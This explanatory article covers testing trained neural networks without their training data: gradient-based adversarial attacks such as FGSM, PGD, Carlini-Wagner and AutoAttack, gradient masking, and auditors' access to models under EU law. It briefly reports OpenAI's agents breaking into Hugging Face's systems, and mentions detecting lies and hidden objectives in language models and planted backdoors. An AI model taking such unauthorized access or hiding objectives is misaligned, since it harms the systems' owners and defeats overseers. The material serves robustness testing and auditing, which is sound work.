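# Testing neural networks for vulnerabilities without the training data, using crafted and corrupted inputs

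## What a tester of a trained network has to work with

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples, called the training data. The trained network then processes new inputs, for example to sort photographs, flag malicious files or transcribe speech. Testing it for vulnerabilities means searching for inputs that it gets wrong but a competent person would get right.

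Testers often lack the training data. Developers may treat it as a trade secret, it may contain personal records, and a company that buys a model may get only the model. Testers can still search for failures because the failures are in the trained network, which runs without the training data. The tests they can try depend mostly on which real examples they have and how much of the network's inner workings they can see.

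### The network as a fixed function

A network's weights don't change after training, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the network as a fixed function F that turns an input x into an output. A greyscale image enters as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear rule, and the next layer repeats the process on the output. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

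A road-sign classifier might score a picture 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "speed limit". If a small alteration to the picture changes the scores to 0.55, 0.42 and 0.03, the answer is still "stop", but the network is much closer to a mistake. Only a tester who sees the scores can tell that the alteration was a step in the right direction, because the answer hasn't changed.

The loss condenses the scores into a single measure of how wrong the network is on one input. For a classifier the usual choice is

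J(θ, x, y) = −log p(y)

where θ stands for all the weights, y for the right answer and p(y) for the score that the network gives to y. A score of 0.90 for the right class makes the loss about 0.1; a score of 0.01 makes it about 4.6. Training moves the weights so that the loss falls. A tester leaves the weights alone and looks for changes to the input that make the loss rise, and the input gradient gives the direction:

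∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) = (∂J/∂x₁, ∂J/∂x₂, …, ∂J/∂xₙ)

The gradient has one entry for each number in the input. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03; if the entry is −3, darkening it by 0.01 raises the loss by the same amount. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that backpropagation, which training already uses to find how each weight affects the loss, computes this gradient efficiently. The calculation needs the weights, the input and the right answer, which a person can usually supply by looking at the picture.

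### Which real examples are to hand

Developers normally set aside some examples from the same source as the training data and don't train on them. This held-out test data gives an estimate of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it is a poor guide to vulnerability. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it got only 1.64% of the held-out digits wrong. Yet they could make it misread every one of its training images with changes that were hard to see.

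A seed input is an ordinary input that a tester alters to make a test. Published studies tend to take their seeds from held-out test data, mainly because it is available, but any ordinary input that the network handles correctly will work. Proxy data are real examples that resemble the training data but did not come from it. They can also supply seeds, and with larger amounts the tester can train their own surrogate model and attack it in place of the target.

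"Without the training data" therefore covers a range of positions, and it helps to start from the one it excludes.

1. The tester has all the training data. This is the developer's own position. It allows a search for wrong labels and under-represented groups, but it does not settle how the network behaves: *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of what auditors need to see, stresses that the same data can produce many different models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings, and that these models can differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness. Someone still has to test the network itself.
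2. The tester has a few ordinary examples, of just the kind that the network was built for. Perhaps the seller included some samples, or the tester went out and photographed thirty road signs. That is plenty for seed inputs. It is too little to train a good surrogate from scratch, or to estimate how often a rare failure occurs.
3. The tester has proxy data only. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), researchers tested Google's commercial image-labelling service without knowing its models or most of its list of labels. They used 100 pictures from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, and kept to pictures that the service labelled correctly. That filter matters. Without it a failure might mean only that the proxy pictures were unlike anything the network was meant to handle.
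4. The tester has no real example at all. Such a test is data-free, and its inputs have to come from random noise or from the model itself.

Auditing rules sometimes determine which data a tester can use. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires bias audits. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the auditor must use records from the tool's actual use, and can turn to other data, such as synthetic inputs, only if those records are too few for a statistically significant result. The rules do not specify how to make the synthetic inputs, though different methods could give quite different audit results.

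### How much of the network the tester sees

With white-box access, the tester has the weights and can compute anything that follows from them, including the input gradient. With score access, the tester can send inputs and get back the scores for some or all classes. With label-only access, the tester gets back only the final label.

| Access | What the tester gets | Input gradient | Who typically has it |
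|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The weights | Exact | Downloader of open weights; buyer of a model file |
| Score | Class scores for each query | An estimate, at the price of many queries | Customer of an online service that reports scores |
| Label-only | The final answer for each query | No direct reading | Customer of a service that reports answers only; owner of a device with a sealed model inside |

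People disagree about whether "white-box" access includes the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reserves the term for an attacker who knows everything, including the training data, and calls an attacker with the weights but no data "gray-box". *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts access to weights, activations and gradients as white-box, and puts training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The separate category suits this subject better, because someone who downloads an open-weight model typically has all the weights and none of the training data, and it would be odd to call their view of the network partial.

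A buyer's access to a model depends on what the seller delivers. A model file gives white-box access. A car or camera with the model sealed inside gives much less. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) cites autonomous cars as a case where a tester sees only the model's final decisions, and adds that neither weights nor scores are available in most real settings. Online services fall in between. Google's service returns a list of labels for each picture, usually the ten most probable in order. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) named the restrictions that customers of such services face: a cap on the number of queries, scores for only the top few classes, or labels without scores.

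Outside auditors' access to models varies, but they tend to get little. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators of the most capable models often can only query them, and get days rather than weeks; two outside organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query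 the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

Some of the reasons companies have for limiting access to their models are good. Charnock and colleagues mention that even the scores a model returns can reveal details of its architecture. Like Casper and colleagues, they favour a compromise in which auditors run their own computations on the model through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. For a tester who wants input gradients, this is nearly as useful as having the model itself.

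Casper and colleagues list the methods that each level of access permits. Queries are enough for test sets, hand-made attacks and searches that don't use gradients, but any method that follows the exact gradient needs white-box access or the interface just described. Goyal and colleagues measured the benefit of deeper access in three simulated audits and found that it varied considerably. In the fairness audit, which estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. Deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. None of the audits was a search for failing inputs, so the fairness result does not show that plain queries would do as well in such a search.

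### What counts as a failure, and how large a change is

A vulnerability is an input that the network gets wrong but a competent person would get right. The person's judgement is the oracle, the tester's means of knowing that an output is wrong. If someone paints a yield sign over a stop sign, "yield" is the correct answer, so the network has not failed. A smudged digit that people read as 3 or 8 with equal confidence does not count either. The definition includes ordinary mistakes. Carlini and Wagner remark that if a classifier is 80% accurate, the other 20% of inputs need no alteration to be misclassified. It also includes planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular pattern in the input triggers.

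In an untargeted search, any wrong answer from the network counts as a success. A targeted search, which is harder, must produce one particular wrong answer, such as "yield" for a stop sign.

Most searches also limit how far the test input may move from its seed, so that the right answer stays the same. This distance can be measured in more than one way. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x = (0.50, 0.20), and the tester changes it to x′ = (0.53, 0.16). The numbers have moved by 0.03 and 0.04. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.04. The L₂ distance, or Euclidean distance, is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

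On real images the two measures can give very different results. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If every number shifts by 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01, which few people would notice, but the Euclidean distance is about 3.9. If one black pixel in a greyscale picture turns white, both distances are 1, so the Euclidean distance is smaller for the visible speck than for the change few people would notice. Carlini and Wagner say that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

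The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the test allows. Under the largest-single-change measure, it requires |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every number in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues justify a very small budget by the precision of the data. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not respond to differences that small. Their own experiments go well beyond that limit, with ε = 0.007 for a photograph and 0.25 for handwritten digits. The change to the digits is easy to see, though people can still read them. A failure "within the budget" may therefore be visible, so the value of ε has to be checked each time. These distances work poorly for text and program files, for which NIST instead describes the constraints that an altered sentence must keep its meaning and an altered program must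 still run.

Crafted and corrupted inputs differ in where the change comes from. A crafted input, or adversarial example, is made by searching for a change that makes the network fail. A corrupted input has been degraded by noise, blur, bad weather, compression or typing errors, independently of the model. Researchers had been crafting messages to get past simple spam filters since 2004. In December 2013 Szegedy and colleagues crafted inputs that fooled deep image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial example"; another group independently found a similar gradient-based method that year. The definition has changed little since then. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still gives the example of a natural-looking picture of a panda, almost identical to the original, that the network classifies as something else.

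Szegedy and colleagues also compared crafted changes with random noise on their handwritten digits. When noise made the digits hardly readable, 51% were still classified correctly, but crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size left none classified correctly. For the small network with the 1.64% test error, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while crafted changes averaging 0.058 caused an error on every image. A network can therefore pass a random noise test even if a small crafted change to any image in the set would cause an error.

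## Why the training data is not needed to find failures

The training data affect a finished network only through its weights. Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov (2025), in *A decade of adversarial examples*, write training as the choice of weights θ that makes the total loss on the training data as small as possible:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L(F_θ(Xᵢ), yᵢ)

Each Xᵢ is a training example and yᵢ is its correct answer. Training uses these examples to choose the weights θ*, but running the finished network only requires computing F_θ*(x) from those weights and a new input x. The argument for testing without the data has four steps.

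1. Whether an input is a failure depends on the finished function and on a competent person's judgement.
2. The weights, together with the network's architecture, fix the function.
3. Someone with the weights can compute the output for any input. Someone who can only send queries can still observe the output for any input they choose.
4. Either kind of access is therefore enough to search for failures. The training data influenced which failures exist, but only by way of the weights.

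Testers can search for failures without the training data, but they cannot check every possible input. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can never rule out failures unless the tester makes further assumptions. Having the training data would not remove this limit, since it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

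Step 1 is the weak step for networks whose right answers can only be learned from past records. A person can see that a picture shows a stop sign, but can't tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay. Without those records, a tester can still find suspicious behaviour, such as a score that jumps when the stated income changes by a cent, but it is harder to tell which of the two scores is wrong.

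Trusov and colleagues object to calling this kind of search an "attack" because, in their view, it uncovers a defect the network already had. The altered pictures do not fool people, so a function that handles them correctly must exist, and a large enough network could in theory approximate it. A crafted input that fools the network is evidence that training produced a different function.

### The linear example

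Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect of small changes with the simplest possible model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the tester adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose that no entry of η may exceed ε. The score rises most if the tester raises every input that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every input that has a negative weight by ε. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the rise is

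ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 to each input, the weighted sum changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0. Each input contributes only 0.0001 on average, but the contributions all have the same sign, so they add up.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. If all the weights have the same size, the score changes by a sum of 10,000 terms, each +0.0001 or −0.0001, and most of them cancel. The average change is zero. The variances of independent terms add up, so the variance of the sum is n(εm)² and its typical size is

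εm√n = 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01

The crafted change is therefore εmn / (εm√n) = √n times as effective, which is 100 times here. Weights of unequal size lower the ratio, to about 80 if they follow a bell curve centered on zero.

Suppose the score is 0.05 away from the point where the answer changes. A crafted change can reach that point by moving each input by 0.0005. Moving each input by the full 0.01 in a random direction succeeds about once in 3.5 million tries, so a tester who tried a million random corruptions would most likely see no failure. The gap between crafted and random changes widens with more inputs. Testing with random noise therefore reveals little about the worst case, and a tester who can read the weights, or estimate their effect through queries, has a large advantage over one who only adds noise.

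Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. They shifted every pixel by 0.25, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, and the error rate rose to 99%. They used the same pattern for every picture, adding it for one digit and subtracting it for the other, and derived it entirely from the weights. They also trained deeper networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size to see whether this would protect them. These networks misread 86.2% or 90.4% of crafted digits, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

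The square root also applies to deep networks, which are not linear, if the boundary between two classes is nearly flat close to the seed input. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a random change must then be roughly √n times as large, in Euclidean distance, as the smallest change that alters the answer. For a network that classifies ordinary photographs, the factor is about 400. If the search is confined to m randomly chosen directions, their theory predicts that the nearest failure will be √(n/m) times the minimum distance away. In tests on four image classifiers, with 1,000 images for each, the average distance was within 10% of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of n. A tester who can explore only 1% of the directions should therefore still find failures at about ten times the minimum distance, and a change of that size can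 still be hard to see in a detailed photograph.

The calculation applies to noise that changes each input independently. Blur and fog change neighbouring pixels together, so a tester has to measure their effect, which can be larger or smaller than the √n estimate.

### Rival explanations of crafted inputs

Small changes to an input can add up, but researchers disagree about why trained networks are so vulnerable to them. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to near-linearity. Designers build networks largely from linear pieces because these are easy to train, and the resulting scores rise or fall steadily as the input moves in one direction. When the researchers moved an image of a digit along a crafted direction, the scores followed nearly straight segments, and the network gave wrong answers over long, unbroken stretches of that path.

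If failures fill broad regions rather than isolated points, a tester can find them with few real examples. The direction in which an input is changed then matters more than the starting point, and a direction that works for one seed will often work for others. Linear scores also become extreme far from any real data. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a digit classifier, and it gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them. A different kind of network, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns, never did so. The researchers acknowledge that linearity does not explain every mistake.

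Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the data. A feature, in their sense, is any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to point to the right class, and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ that the budget allows:

useful: E[y·f(x)] > 0

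robust: E[min_δ y·f(x + δ)] > 0

Ilyas and colleagues claim that ordinary data are full of features that are useful but not robust. People can't see these features, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" trained a new network on pictures that all looked mislabelled to a person. A picture of a dog, for example, was altered slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and was then labelled "cat". The new network was tested on normal pictures with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it got 63.3% right when the wrong labels had been picked at random. It got 43.7% right when each class had always been replaced with the same other class, so that the visible content of the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would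 score 10% and normal training 95.3%. The new network can only have learned this from the slight alterations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in pictures of real cats.

The result is not conclusive. Traces of robust features could explain a small part of the 63.3%, though not the 43.7%. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran made crafted inputs that use no fragile features, so fragile features can't be the only reason crafted inputs work. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful. They were extracted from networks trained on labelled examples, and they may be less useful to networks that learn in other ways.

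Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, offer a third account, in which a model's ordinary errors are enough to explain its vulnerability. For a simple artificial dataset with many dimensions, they proved that a model's overall error rate limits how far the average input can be from the nearest mistake. The limit holds for any model, so even a very accurate one has mistakes close to most inputs. Their proof covers only that dataset, and they present its extension to real images as a hypothesis.

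Who is right hardly matters to a tester who has the weights, because the input gradient gives a damaging direction whatever its origin. The dispute matters more to a tester who must train a surrogate model and hope that its failures transfer to the target. If fragile features are responsible, the proxy data need to contain the same invisible patterns as the training data, and photographs of the same objects from a different source might not. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled pictures. Inputs crafted against the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these pictures, as the researchers' theory predicts. The theory also implies that looking through the training data would not reveal these weaknesses, since people can't see the patterns.

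### What a tester loses without the data

Without the training data, a tester can still show that the network misreads a particular altered stop sign, or 40 of 100 altered signs. Estimating the share of signs it misreads on real roads requires a representative sample of the signs it will encounter. The training data alone would not provide that estimate, because the network was fitted to them. The tester instead needs held-out examples from the same source and a description of where they came from.

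Without the training data, testers lose a source of realistic seed inputs. This is a small loss for road signs but a serious one for factory sensor readings or rare medical scans, where an outsider may not know what an ordinary input looks like. Failures on random noise still count, but users may never encounter them.

Casper and colleagues note that training data let auditors trace a problem back to the developer's decisions. For instance, if auditors learn that an unrepresentative group rated a system's answers, they know which social biases to look for. Other researchers have examined widely used training sets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material in them. Auditors can rarely tell from behaviour alone whether a wrong answer comes from bad labels, missing examples or the training method. Repairing the network may also require data.

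If a test question was also a training example, the network may have memorized the answer, and the measured accuracy will be too high. A tester who can't compare the two sets may not notice the overlap. Overlap undermines accuracy scores much more than searches for crafted inputs, because any failure found in such a search is real.

Trusov and colleagues warn that someone who can alter even a small part of the training data can plant a backdoor. An auditor without the data can't inspect it for the planted examples, and has to look for the trigger in the network's behaviour or weights instead.

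### How much access auditors need

Casper and colleagues argue that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit. This is compatible with the four steps above, because a search that is possible can still be poor. An auditor limited to queries has to guess which inputs to try, and such guesses tend to miss crafted inputs and backdoors. The auditor also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

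Advocates of gradient methods also argue that many query-based searches indirectly estimate a gradient that could be computed exactly from the weights. Their case is strongest for images, where gradient methods dominate. For language models, they concede that some gradient-free methods are competitive, though the two approaches tend to find different failures.

While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a more limited argument, that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because queries work for any type of model, show how the system really behaves, and carry less risk than deeper access.

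Newer measurements suggest that even limited access to a model's internals helps a lot. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to detect lies in the replies of four language models, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, the average score was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, it was 0.92, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the detectors' training data.

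Goyal and colleagues also mention an auditing game in which a team with the weights and the training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the game can't show how much the data contributed.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that deeper access would leak trade secrets by saying that other industries have solved similar problems. Auditors could work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's 300 or so inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules could bind them, as in financial auditing. They could also develop tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the developer would then run those tests on the real ones. This would help with privacy too, since the auditors would never need to read the personal records. Casper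 and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build an interface that is both flexible and secure. Some seemingly harmless internal values could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

### Why the data is missing, and what EU law provides

Testers cannot get much training data because of trade secrecy and privacy. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that companies are disclosing less about their data and model designs to keep an advantage. Size is another obstacle, since a model file may fit on one disk when the text used to train it does not. Someone who downloads a network, adapts it and passes it on may also never have had the original data.

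Outside auditors of the most capable models rarely see any training data, and *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access to it as "currently highly limited". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, and place information about training data in the highest and most experimental level. Even at that level, they ask for a detailed breakdown of what the datasets contain rather than the datasets themselves.

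The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the information it has requested is insufficient. The Commission may demand access through APIs, which are interfaces for sending queries, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may fine a provider that refuses.

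The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details of this access in July 2026. The access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't watch the evaluation. Independent experts who work for the Commission must keep business secrets confidential.

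The list does not include training data. It is open-ended, so the omission does not rule out a demand for the data, but the regulation grants no explicit right to it. The Commission can also learn about training through the Act's separate power to request information and documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls that power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office needs reliable information about how companies trained their models. A company's answer may describe the data without including it. Even without the data, the Commission's experts could use the weights to run every gradient-based search for failing inputs.

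## Crafting failing inputs from the weights

A tester who has the weights and a single ordinary input can search for a failure by following the input gradient:

1. Choose a seed input that the network classifies correctly, and set the perturbation budget ε.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move the input a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the move went outside the budget, return the input to the nearest point inside it. This step is the projection.
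5. If the network's answer is now wrong, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

A person then checks that the altered input still deserves the original answer.

### A worked example with two inputs

Take a tiny network that reads two numbers, a and b, and computes one score:

s(a, b) = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a + b − 0.6)

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. Each max(0, …) is a type of unit common in image networks that passes on a positive value and replaces a negative one with 0. The seed is a = 0.5, b = 0.4. The first unit gives 0.6 and the second 0.3, so the score is 0.3 and the answer is A.

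Both units are switched on at the seed, so the score nearby is (2a − b) − (a + b − 0.6) = a − 2b + 0.6, and its gradient is (1, −2). The score rises with a and falls twice as fast with b, so a tester who wants a wrong answer lowers a and raises b.

| Change to each number | a | b | First unit | Second unit | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | A |
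| 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06 | A |
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 | B |

The score falls by three times the step, so the class flips once the step exceeds 0.1. The calculation used one seed and the two units' coefficients, but no training data.

Random changes of up to 0.12 in each number would also flip the class, but only about once in 64 tries. Trying that many is practical with only two input numbers, but the previous section's linear explanation shows why random search becomes hopeless with thousands.

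### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes the whole move at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every input number moves up or down by the full budget. In the example, the right answer is A and the loss rises as the score falls, so the signs are (−1, +1). Setting ε = 0.12 gives the last row of the table. The method needs only one gradient calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.1 to make a network misclassify about 87% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

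FGSM finds the worst change within the budget if the score is linear throughout it. Real networks are nonlinear, and a network can learn to resist FGSM's single step while remaining vulnerable to other changes within the same budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained on FGSM inputs with ε = 8/255 classified 84.89% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00% under a stronger set of attacks with the same budget. After the same kind of training with ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 61.58%. A tester who used only FGSM could easily have missed the failure at ε = 8/255.

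Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made repeated small steps the standard test. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where α is the step size, t counts the steps and Π is the projection. For a budget on the largest single change, the projection is easy: any number that has moved more than ε from its seed value goes back to exactly ε away, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the end of the range.

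With ε = 0.12 and α = 0.04, PGD lowers the example's score from 0.30 to 0.18, 0.06 and then −0.06 in three steps. With ε = 0.08 and α = 0.05, it finds no failing input. The first step lowers the score to 0.15. The second would reach (0.40, 0.50), but the projection pulls the input back to (0.42, 0.48), where the score is 0.06 and further steps change nothing. No failing input exists in this case, because both units stay on throughout the permitted square, so the score is linear there and lowest at the corner PGD reached. Real networks have far too many units for such a short argument, and proving that no failure exists requires the methods in the section on proofs.

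The result also depends on where the search starts. With the seed at a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and a budget of 0.25, the second unit is now off. Steps of 0.05 from the seed lead to (0.15, 0.35), where both units are off, the score is exactly 0 and the gradient is (0, 0), so the search is stuck on a tie. If the search starts from (0.4, 0.4) instead, which is also within the budget, it reaches (0.25, 0.45) in three steps, with the projection twice pulling b back to 0.45. The score there is −0.05 and the answer is B.

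Testers therefore run PGD from several random points inside the budget. Madry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times on individual images, both digits and photographs, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They took this as a sign that other gradient methods were unlikely to find much worse inputs. This is good evidence for the networks they tested, but it can't rule out a rare, more damaging input that every run missed.

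They also used PGD for training. In this method, called adversarial training, the developer crafts failing inputs against the current weights, trains on them with their correct labels, and repeats this as the weights change. Most of the strongest defences are still variants of adversarial training.

### The smallest change that works

PGD answers a yes-or-no question about one budget. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t:

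minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z stands for the logits. The first term is the squared Euclidean norm of the change. The second is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than the target. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed all the others, and with κ = 0 any lead is enough.

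The number c sets the relative weight of the two terms. In the two-input example, with B as the target and κ = 0, f equals the score wherever the score is positive. With c = 0.1, the best change is (−0.05, +0.10), which leaves a score of 0.05, so the attack fails. With c = 0.12, the best change is (−0.06, +0.12), which puts the input exactly on the boundary. Carlini and Wagner find the smallest c that works by repeatedly halving an interval.

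That change has a Euclidean length of 0.134, compared with 0.141 for the equal-step change that reaches the boundary, (−0.1, +0.1). FGSM changes both numbers by the same amount, whereas the Carlini-Wagner search changes b more because b has more effect. The search takes longer, since each image needs many rounds of optimisation for each value of c.

Carlini and Wagner made the method reliable in two ways. They compared seven candidates for f and found that using logits worked better than using softmax probabilities. They also wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can take any value, so every pixel stays in its permitted range without clipping.

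### AutoAttack's four parts

PGD still requires the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss. A poor choice makes a network look safer than it is, and developers testing their own defences have little incentive to notice. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks with fixed settings.

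APGD-CE runs PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss and adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with large steps, and whenever progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far.

APGD-DLR uses the same procedure with a different loss, because the ordinary one can stop giving a usable gradient. Suppose there are two classes and the right one leads by 5 logits. Softmax gives the other class about 0.0067, and the gradient is proportional to that number. Now multiply every logit by 100. No answer changes on any input, but the lead is 500 and the other class's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a standard 32-bit number can only store as zero. The computed gradient vanishes and PGD stands still. The "difference of logits ratio" avoids this:

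DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

where z_y is the logit of the right class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. A factor of 100 appears above and below the line and cancels. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on a ten-class problem is all of them.

Like Carlini and Wagner's attack, FAB searches for the smallest change, but with less computation. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current input and steps to the closest point on it, biasing the step toward the seed. It also targets nine wrong classes. Because it minimises distance directly, rescaling the logits doesn't slow it down.

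Square Attack queries the network for its scores up to 5,000 times and uses no gradients, so it can succeed where the other three attacks have no useful gradient to follow.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images, as Croce and Hein point out. For example, if two attacks each break 40 out of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but 50% against both.

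Croce and Hein ran the combined attack, AutoAttack, on more than 50 models from recent papers. In all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* still shows a gap between attacks. For one type of network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

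### When the gradient misleads

When a gradient search finds no failing inputs, either the network resists small changes or the gradient is useless and failing inputs still exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and it has often made networks seem more robust than they were.

This could easily happen with the two-input network. Suppose the developer adds a "defence" that rounds a and b to the nearest 0.02 before they enter the network. A very small change in either number then doesn't affect the score, so the gradient at the seed is (0, 0) and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the input. But rounding doesn't change (0.38, 0.52), which the network still classifies as B, so the fault remains even though these attacks can no longer find it.

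In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations that claimed, without proof, to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's paper had set on the attacker. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, including that of Madry and colleagues.

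Their attacks repair the gradient differently depending on how the defence spoils it. For a step such as rounding, the tester runs the real defended network forwards to get its answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding were not there. In the example, this recovers (1, −2), and the search succeeds. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence changes the input at random, a single gradient is mostly noise, so the tester averages gradients over many random draws. If the defence runs a long optimisation loop that makes gradients vanish or explode, the tester rewrites the problem in other variables so that the gradient doesn't pass through the loop.

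Carlini and Wagner had already encountered a similar case of enlarged logits. Defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial inputs, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It did this by making the logits very large. Their attack works on the logits and succeeded against this defence every time.

Most of the checks that testers now run come from the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed:

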